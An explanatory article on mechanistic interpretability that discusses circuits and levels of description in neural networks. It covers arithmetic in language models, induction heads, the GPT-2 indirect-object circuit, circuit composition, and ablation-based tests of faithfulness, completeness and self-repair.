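# Testing high-level descriptions of neural network circuits

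## Circuits, gates and levels of description

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network produces the right outputs, but no programmer writes down the procedure it uses, so researchers have to recover it from the weights and the numbers the network computes when it runs. A common approach is to group many small parts into a larger unit, describe that unit as something simple, such as a logic gate or a variable in a program, and explain the network's behaviour by how the units connect. Such a description is a hypothesis that can match every output and still be wrong about how the network computes them.

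### The parts of a network

In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and applies a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result for a particular input is the neuron's activation. A component is any part of the network that an analyst treats as one unit. It may be a single neuron or a block of thousands. If it contains more than one neuron, its activation is a vector (a list of numbers).

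Language models are mostly transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, blocks of neurons that work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components pass information along. Every position has a long vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so an early component can directly influence a much later one. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

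A network's computational graph has a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph that an analyst claims produces a given behaviour. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) usually take attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, but they note that analysts can define circuits at many levels of detail, from whole layers down to single neurons. A description such as "the circuit for addition" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what counts as a node.

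A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The essay attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

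Researchers test claims about these parts by changing their activations. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as its average, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run.

### Levels in a computer chip

Computer hardware is the standard comparison because its levels are known. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A transistor is a switch with three terminals. A handful of them make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Several gates make a one-bit adder, which takes two one-bit signals and outputs their sum and a carry. One-bit adders help make up the byte-wide adder in the chip's arithmetic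 unit, which a game such as Donkey Kong uses whenever it needs a sum. An engineer debugging the game can think about the adder without considering its transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time in a simulation of the chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Such a transistor belongs to something like an adder, which that game happened to need at that point and the others did not, so it is not specific to Donkey Kong. The experiment cleanly showed the causal effect of each removal but revealed very little about the level at which the chip makes sense. Jonas and Kording also had the complete wiring diagram, which did not supply the missing levels either.

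Higher levels are easier to follow partly because they leave things out. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* gives the example of a personal computer. A person can follow an account of how the processor, memory and keyboard interface work together to carry out a function, but that account is approximate. An exact account has to describe the integrated circuits, which involve too much detail to hold in mind at once. Engineers design chips so that the modules stay fairly separate, but nobody designs a trained network that way, so researchers have to check case by case whether one has clean levels.

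### The early claim about gates in vision networks

A gate, applied to networks, is a unit whose output is a simple function, such as AND, OR or a sum, of the outputs of the units feeding it. The idea that learned networks contain gates owes a good deal to the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, whose introduction says that one can find circuits in vision networks implementing AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.)

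The body of the essay offers less on this than the introduction suggests. Its main worked case is a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, where two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to either. The essay calls this pattern "unioning over cases", which is close to OR, and remarks that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit "XOR like properties". A car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below would be a natural candidate for AND, though the essay does not present it as one. The essay never checks the output for each combination of inputs, as one would for a gate on a chip. It was an introduction to a research programme and described its own broad claims as speculative, but it did commit to the standard that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict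 what will change when the weights are edited.

### What a macro-level description contains

A macro-level description, or abstraction, of a network needs a grouping of components, a map from their activations to high-level values, and an algorithm that relates those values. For a gate on a chip, the grouping is a few transistors, the map assigns 1 to high voltages and 0 to low voltages, and the algorithm is the gate's truth table. A description that lacks any of these is not definite enough to test. For instance, "these neurons handle the carry" specifies a grouping but not which activations mean "carry" and which mean "no carry".

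A nutrition example in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows the difference between the grouping and the map. The detailed model has variables for the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrates, fat and protein, and the diner's body mass index. The simpler model drops the restaurant, merges the three nutrients into one variable, calories, and keeps the dish and the body mass index. The grouping puts the three nutrients together, and the map defines which combinations of them count as the same number of calories. A starchy meal and a fatty one therefore get the same calorie value if their totals match.

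Whether a workable algorithm exists then depends on the facts. Suppose fat affected body mass apart from its calories. Two meals with equal calories but different amounts of fat could affect body mass differently, and no rule based on calories alone could predict both effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the general terms marginalization for ignoring variables, variable merge for grouping them, and value merge for collapsing their values.

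The requirement that the pieces fit together has a compact form. *Research agenda*, an essay on formalising abstractions of computations, writes a computation as a set of states and a function that takes each state to the next. Let $f$ be one step of the full computation, $g$ one step of the simple algorithm, and $\tau$ the map from full states to simple ones. The abstraction is consistent if, for every state $s$,

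$$\tau(f(s)) = g(\tau(s)).$$

The equation means that running the network for a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step. Formal causal abstraction requires the same agreement even after someone has intervened on the states. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since the whole network taken as its own abstraction satisfies the equation, and so does a map that sends every state to a single value. The essay therefore also requires that the abstraction be small and help predict something of interest about the output. It concedes that most real abstractions will satisfy the equation only approximately, so someone has to decide how much error is tolerable.

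### Selecting parts and merging them

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares two different ways of making a network's graph smaller to keeping one chapter of a book and writing a summary of the whole book. The chapter fixes its own words exactly but leaves the rest of the book unconstrained, while the summary loosely constrains the whole book without determining any particular sentence.

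A typical selected description is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The circuit describes in detail what a few components do on one narrow kind of sentence, and doesn't cover anything else the model does. An example of a merged description is the familiar account of image networks, in which early layers detect edges and curves and later layers assemble them into objects. This account applies to any image but doesn't predict the network's exact output.

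A selected circuit may omit a part that contributes to the behaviour, and a merged unit may combine states that the rest of the network treats differently. Many descriptions can contain both errors, because an analyst first picks out the components that matter for a task and then groups them into units, each with its own role. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses separate tracks to score how well a method locates the right subgraph and how well it locates a high-level variable in a layer's activations.

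"Leaving out" a component is also ambiguous. Marginalization, as *Causal Abstraction* defines it, links the dropped variable's inputs directly to whatever the variable affected, which preserves its influence. Ablating everything outside a circuit removes that influence. A description can therefore correctly summarize the intact network even if the parts it names could not produce the same behavior alone.

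### Two-digit addition

Two-digit addition is a convenient test case because it has a well-known algorithm with an obvious internal variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum 27 + 64.

| Variable | How the algorithm sets it | Value for 27 + 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ones sum | Add the ones digits | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Carry | 1 if the ones sum exceeds 9, otherwise 0 | 1 |
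| Ones digit of the answer | Remainder of the ones sum after division by 10 | 1 |
| Tens part of the answer | Add the tens digits and the carry | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 |

The benchmark uses the same algorithm, though its text describes carrying only when the ones digits add up to more than 10. That must be a slip, because 25 + 35 would then equal 50.

This description fits a network only if the activations of some component, or group of components, fall into two classes that match the carry on every input. The sums 27 + 64 and 38 + 15 both carry a 1, so they must be in the same class, while 18 + 11 has no carry and must be in the other. Changing 27 to 57 should not move the first sum to the other class, since the ones digits stay the same. The later parts of the network must also use this state to produce the tens digit, because an activation can track the carry perfectly without affecting anything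 downstream. If they do use it, then switching the state from 1 to 0 during 27 + 64, with all else left alone, should make the network output 81.

Correct answers establish none of this. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction between three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates it with a cash register. The first level is what the register computes, which is addition. The second is how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, and the third is the hardware that carries out those steps, such as gears or silicon. Many algorithms compute the same sums. For example, a table listing all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers with their answers would always give the right answer without using a carry step.

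Real language models seem to offer another alternative. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Llama 3.1 8B represents a number as positions on several circles, one for each of the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds two numbers by combining their positions on each circle separately. On the circle for 100, 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4 degrees. These add up to 327.6 degrees, the position of 91. This gives the correct tens digit without any step that checks whether 7 + 4 exceeds 9.

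*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that account, traces the additions to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, with separate clusters for the different circles. The evidence is good but has gaps. The published examples are mostly small sums and questions about months and days, so applying the account to 27 + 64 is an extrapolation. Goodfire also notes that its steering experiments pushed the circles to many times their natural size. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a related conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They think the three mid-sized models they studied add by manipulating numbers laid out on a helix.

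Some networks do calculate digit by digit. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition and found that it split the task into parallel streams, one per digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry when spaces separate the digits of its output. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack this representation because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

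It is still unclear whether Llama 3.1 8B has a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues report that it adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but searches for the carry along a rotated direction in its activations have not found it reliably. Mueller and colleagues also could not find it reliably, and suggest that the model may have no carry variable or may store one in a nonlinear form that their methods cannot detect.

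## How the output of one circuit feeds a larger one

If a transformer computes the carry in 27 + 64, it has to pass the result to later parts through the residual stream. A circuit that ends by writing a vector to the stream can therefore be part of a larger circuit.

### Reading from the stream and writing to it

Each attention head has four sets of weights. Three of them read from the stream. At every position, the query weights produce a vector for what the head is looking for, the key weights produce a vector to match against, and the value weights produce the information that the position would pass on. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions, and the output weights write the result back to the stream. If $x_j$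 is the stream at position $j$, the head adds this vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the equation separates the query and key weights, which determine where information comes from, and the value and output weights, which determine what information moves.

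A later head can read an earlier head's output vector through its query, key or value matrix. In query composition, the vector changes the query that the later head compares with the keys, and in key composition, it changes which positions match the query. In value composition, the attention pattern is unchanged, and the vector becomes part of the information that the later head moves. Two heads joined by value composition act much like one head that moves information in two hops, so an analyst can multiply their matrices and treat the pair as a unit. Heads joined by query or key composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way.

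Two heads that share a stream don't necessarily communicate. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream can have thousands, so two heads can easily use directions that don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues estimated the strength of each possible link by multiplying the early head's output weights by the later head's input weights and comparing the size of the product with that of random matrices. This method uses only the weights, so it measures what a head could pick up, not what it uses on a given sentence. Because of a bug, their first diagram of these links, for a small two-layer model, showed only key composition with a single early head. The corrected version shows more links.

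### The induction head

The induction head is a clear, small example of one attention head using another's output. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Mary" again, the induction head makes "Smith" a more likely prediction.

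1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from "Smith" to the word before it. It writes a vector at "Smith" that encodes "the preceding token was Mary".
2. An induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "Mary". Its key weights read the vector that the first head left at "Smith", so the query and key match there.
3. The induction head attends to "Smith", copies it and raises its score as the next word.

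Key composition links the two heads. Without it, the induction head could not find the word that followed "Mary", because the residual stream at "Smith" would contain no information about the word before it. An analyst who studied only the previous-token head would see a seemingly trivial attention pattern and miss the head's function.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. In a correction, they reported that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

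Longer chains can have extra parts too. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines five-layer transformers trained on a task with two such look-ups in a row. One of the circuits has the four units that theory predicts: a previous-token head, two matching heads and a readout. It also has three additional components that raise accuracy but aren't included in standard accounts of induction.

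### The indirect object circuit, head by head

In GPT-2 small, the induction mechanism is part of a larger circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In the earlier example, Mary and John are each named once, and then John is named again, so the right answer is "Mary".

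"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the model's output with a method called path patching. The researchers ran the model on an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along the direct path to a chosen receiver, with the other heads held at their normal values. If the path matters, this should shrink the gap between the logits of "Mary", the correct name, and "John". Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gap normally averages 3.56, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

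The table lists the heads by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Where its message goes | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads | The token before this one was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Where the first "John" is |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Where the first "John" is |
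| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name-mover heads | Avoid "John" and its position |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Output | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Output | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Output | Mostly raises "Mary" once the name-movers are gone |

The evidence is strongest for the name-movers. Patching their direct path to the output caused a large drop, and they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. For the name-movers, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads passed the opposite test, which checks whether the name is among the lowest predictions.

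The evidence for the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) is that patching their path to the name-movers' queries made the name-movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from elsewhere. Path patching pointed to the induction and duplicate-token heads. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in these heads' outputs, the preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

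The evidence is weaker for heads earlier in the circuit. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random text, as duplicate-token heads should, but 0.10 doesn't. Wang and colleagues describe 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" members of their classes. They also left out some checks on the weights for lack of time. The backup class is the loosest. To find it, they removed the name-movers and kept the eight strongest unassigned heads above an arbitrary threshold. Only four of these closely resembled name-movers.

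### The same circuit drawn as messages

The circuit can be summarized as a short chain. The previous-token heads provide the keys for the induction heads. The induction and duplicate-token heads pass the position where the repeated name first appeared to the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads shift the name-movers' attention away from the repeated name, and the name-movers copy the name that remains. The chain uses all three kinds of composition. The induction mechanism is now a subcircuit, and its output serves as a pointer to a position instead of a copied word.

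This description is easier to make predictions from than a list of 26 heads. It implies, for example, that repeating the correct name should make the model more likely to prefer the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis doesn't cover.

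A still simpler description is the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues offer: find all the names, remove the duplicated one and output the one left. It is less accurate than it looks. They inserted S-inhibition outputs from a sentence in which the first two names had swapped places. The duplicated name was still "John", so an algorithm that passes along only the name would still answer "Mary". The average score instead fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the model now preferred "John". They summarize experiments of this kind with

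$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ and $S_{\text{tok}}$ are 1 if the position or name signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. A macro-level description of this circuit therefore needs a variable for *where* the duplicate is, even though the sentence-level rule never mentions position.

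The three-step algorithm also omits the negative name-movers, which Wang and colleagues guess may help the model to hedge. The circuit omits the MLP layers, though removing all but the first changes the average score to −1.1. Most of the heads that write names also affect predictions on repeated random tokens, so the class name "name-mover" describes only their job in this task. When several heads feed one receiver, an arrow between classes doesn't specify whether the receiver combines their outputs as an AND, an OR or a sum.

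### Separating circuits and joining them

If circuits are parts, researchers should be able to isolate one, remove it without damaging its neighbours, or reuse it elsewhere. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested isolation and removal. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images, where each of the other three showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then froze the network and searched for a subset of its weights that could judge "inside" and ignore "touching". If the network computes the two separately, this subset should succeed only on cases that depend on "inside", and removing it should damage mainly those cases. Similarly, if a network adds digit by digit and has a separate subnetwork for carrying, removing that subnetwork should leave the ones digit correct but lose the carry, so an answer that requires one, such as 91, would become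 81.

The results were mixed. Many networks showed the expected pattern, including a small language model that had to check whether subjects and verbs agreed. In an image network trained on the number of shapes and whether they touched, "touching" had a compact subnetwork, but "number" was spread out. Three of the result patterns did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialized networks. That control is important because searching for a useful subset of weights is itself a kind of training, and can find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. Lepori and colleagues excluded the vision transformer because it never learned the tasks well enough. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in language but not in vision.

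In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) combined circuits. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, and found a set of neurons for each operation that could perform it with the other neurons held at their average values. Given A B C, "repeat" outputs A B C A B C, "reverse" outputs C B A, and "echo" outputs A B C C. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can perform echo, but their union performs it correctly 78% of the time.

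Other unions did worse. Joining "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, with "reverse" gave 33% on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. Joining circuits also made them worse at some of their original tasks. The reverse circuit alone reversed strings with up to 96% accuracy, but its union with swap reached 45%.

The 78% is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. The full model had learned echo during training, so the union recovers a skill the model already had, using more of its neurons. A stricter test would compare the union with the repeat circuit plus an equally large random set of neurons. A union also doesn't specify how one circuit feeds another, and even if the output of repeat did go into reverse, it is hard to see how echo would result. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added neurons may shift the first circuit's activations into a form that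 the model can already handle.

Some direct evidence suggests that composition needs its own components. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. Some proofs use one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others nest one rule inside another, as in "(p and q) or r", where the proof of the first half becomes the input to the "or" step. The circuits for nested proofs contained "bridge" components that were absent from the single-rule circuits, so a union of the single-rule circuits would have missed them. In a model with most of its weights set to zero, removing the bridges lowered accuracy on nested proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

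Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, joined far more circuits and chose how to connect them. They extracted 39 circuits from the speech model HuBERT, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit only detects whether its own sound is present. Simple unions of two vowel circuits performed poorly, both because some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser one dominates, and because a weight that one circuit depends on can harm another.

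Their method deals with the first problem by rescaling the circuits according to their density. For the second, it goes through the network one matrix at a time and merges the circuits' versions of each matrix only if every detector's score stays within 0.02 of its previous value. It merges circuits in pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. The resulting tree records what each group shares, so a conflict with a newly added circuit doesn't undo earlier sharing. On the 15 vowels, this method reached 81.8% accuracy, against 82.3% for separate circuits and 77.9% for adding one circuit at a time. The complete HuBERT model scored 86.4%.

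To transcribe a syllable, another circuit identifies whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The system then sends the recording to the merged vowel and consonant modules and puts their outputs in that order. It transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, only slightly fewer than the 66.0% transcribed by the same pipeline with 39 fully separate circuits. At least some sounds share a version of 99.5% of the matrices, but all the sounds share a single version of only 30.3%.

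The comparison with separate circuits is a good control for the merging, but it doesn't test whether HuBERT itself recognizes syllables this way. Wei and colleagues designed the order-then-sounds pipeline, and no circuit in it had to read another circuit's vector from the stream. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment closer to one circuit feeding another. The researchers extracted modules for adding, multiplying and squaring from one network and chained them to calculate both $a(a+b)$ and $a^2 + ab$ without retraining. This shows that the modules are reusable, but the researchers converted each module's output back into the format of the original tasks before passing it on, so the network's own connections didn't have to carry the intermediate result.

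### One algorithm, changing heads

Studying the same circuit over time gives stronger support for describing circuits by their messages. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. The model's performance on IOI did not drop, because other heads took over.

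Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps, which match the last three links of the chain in GPT-2 small. They identified the relevant heads again in each saved copy of the model. For each step, they then measured the effect of disabling those heads as a share of the effect of disabling every head that could influence the same receiver. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady through 300 billion tokens of training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

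A description that assigns the job to head 4.6 is false for most of that training run, while "a name-mover copies the name that the S-inhibition heads leave over" remains true. This is a good reason to prefer the higher-level description, but it is weaker evidence that the description is complete. The three measurements came from the algorithm found at the end, so they show that those links continued to matter but could miss a change elsewhere. A share of 50% also leaves a lot of room for other routes. Even the classes of heads vary somewhat between models. The smallest of these models has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and heads of the kind that lower the right name in GPT-2 small help in Pythia by lowering the wrong one.

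Retraining a model from a different random start also changes its heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs and matched each head to the most similar one in the other copies. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it, as one would expect if different heads write similar information to it. This comparison is rough because the measure for the stream ignores rotations, while the measure for heads compares attention patterns directly.

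Even the class-level account may not carry over from one model family to another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, picked out heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters and replaced each group's output with its average. Removing the previous-token heads in this way cut IOI accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B. The heads that mattered most were the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B and the name-movers in OLMoE.

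Xu's finding that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time calls for caution, because Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy. The main comparison doesn't depend on GPT-2, but it does depend on removing whole groups of heads, which has effects that are hard to interpret. Removing the name-movers from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy by 7 points, as if they did nothing useful. But when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, 20 more than from removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model began to prefer the wrong name.

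## Testing a circuit by removing parts or running it alone

To test a circuit by ablation, a researcher first picks a behaviour and a score that measures it, such as the share of sums a model gets right or the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". The researcher then chooses what will replace the activations that the test removes. Next, the researcher either removes the circuit and runs the rest of the network, or removes everything else and runs the circuit alone, and compares the score with the intact model's. If the circuit produces the behaviour, removing it should lower the score sharply, and running it alone should hardly change the score.

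### What to put in place of a removed part

The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An average removes what varies between those sentences, such as which name a head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head passes on a name. Another option is resampling, which is activation patching from a different input.

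A made-up network that adds two-digit numbers shows how much this choice can matter. One component has an activation of 6 if there is a carry and 4 if there isn't. A later part subtracts 4, halves the result, adds it to the two tens digits and rounds to the nearest whole number. Other parts of the network produce the ones digit of the answer. The test set is 27 + 64, 18 + 11, 21 + 34 and 42 + 13, and only the first sum has a carry.

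| Replacement | Activation | Effect | Correct out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 4, 4 | All answers are right | 4 |
| Zero | 0 | 27 + 64 gives 61, and 21 + 34 gives 35 | 0 |
| Average of the four sums | 4.5 | 27 + 64 gives 81 | 3 |
| Activation from one of the four at random | 4 or 6 | Some sums lose or gain a carry | 2.5 on average |
| Best constant | 4 | 27 + 64 gives 81 | 3 |

Replacing the component's output with zero makes the component appear necessary for every sum, while replacing it with the average makes it appear necessary only for the sum with a carry, which is correct here. Zero disrupts the other three sums because it removes the offset of 4 that the later part needs. The average can also mislead. If none of the four sums had a carry, the average would be 4, and the component would look unused.

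Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or push it into a state it never met in training. They propose using the constant that does the least harm:

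$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. Any extra damage from replacing $A$ with zero, its average or a resampled value must therefore be spoofing.

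For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the average. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the value that replaced it. But optimising the constant tunes the damaged network to the task, so a component can look unimportant because a well-chosen constant happens to do its job on most of the test inputs, as 4 does in the made-up network.

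### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned the test into three criteria. Let $F(M)$ be the average score of the full model and $F(C)$ the average score of the circuit $C$ when everything outside it is ablated. Faithfulness requires that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

be small. For their circuit the difference was 0.46, against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the behaviour. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, expresses the same idea as a ratio and pairs it with a score for necessity:

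$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(M \setminus C)}{F(M)},$$

where $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit removed.

A circuit can score perfectly when tested by running it alone, yet score zero when tested by removing it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Removing the first circuit changes nothing because the second still produces the answer. An account that mentions only the first circuit is faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism.

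Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same parts, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole first circuit, nothing remains of the proposed explanation, while the model still succeeds through its second circuit. The difference is large and exposes the omission.

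Minimality rules out idle parts. For each part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

The set $K$ is needed because a circuit can include two copies of the same mechanism. Removing a part of one copy then has no effect until the other copy is removed.

The indirect object circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original score. It did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness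 alone could not distinguish them, but random subsets were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, given the information that the replacement values leave in place. A large drop after removing a set of parts shows that the model needs something in that set. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

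### When other parts compensate

Redundancy is a practical problem in the indirect object circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the score fell by only 5% because the backup name-movers compensated, an effect researchers call self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect with different prompts and a starting gap of 2.57. Removing the three name-movers changed the gap by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Testing the heads one at a time would have underestimated both groups, because the backups compensated for missing name-movers and contributed little while the name-movers were present.

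Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect twice. If $S$ is the removed set and $u$ is a candidate head, its score is

$$\text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is gone} \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is present}.$$

Backups score high, while heads that are irrelevant or matter equally in both conditions score about zero. Ranking heads by this score placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just detecting heads that react to any disturbance. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The 94% somewhat overstates the method's success, because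 Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name-movers first.

A small effect after removal can have different causes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates two of them with a toy model in which an early part sends a signal $x$ to the output and a later part adds a correction. In one version, the later part supplies the lost value when $x$ is missing. In the other, the later part always adds $-x$, which cancels the signal. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions, but the output depends on the information $x$ normally carries only in the first.

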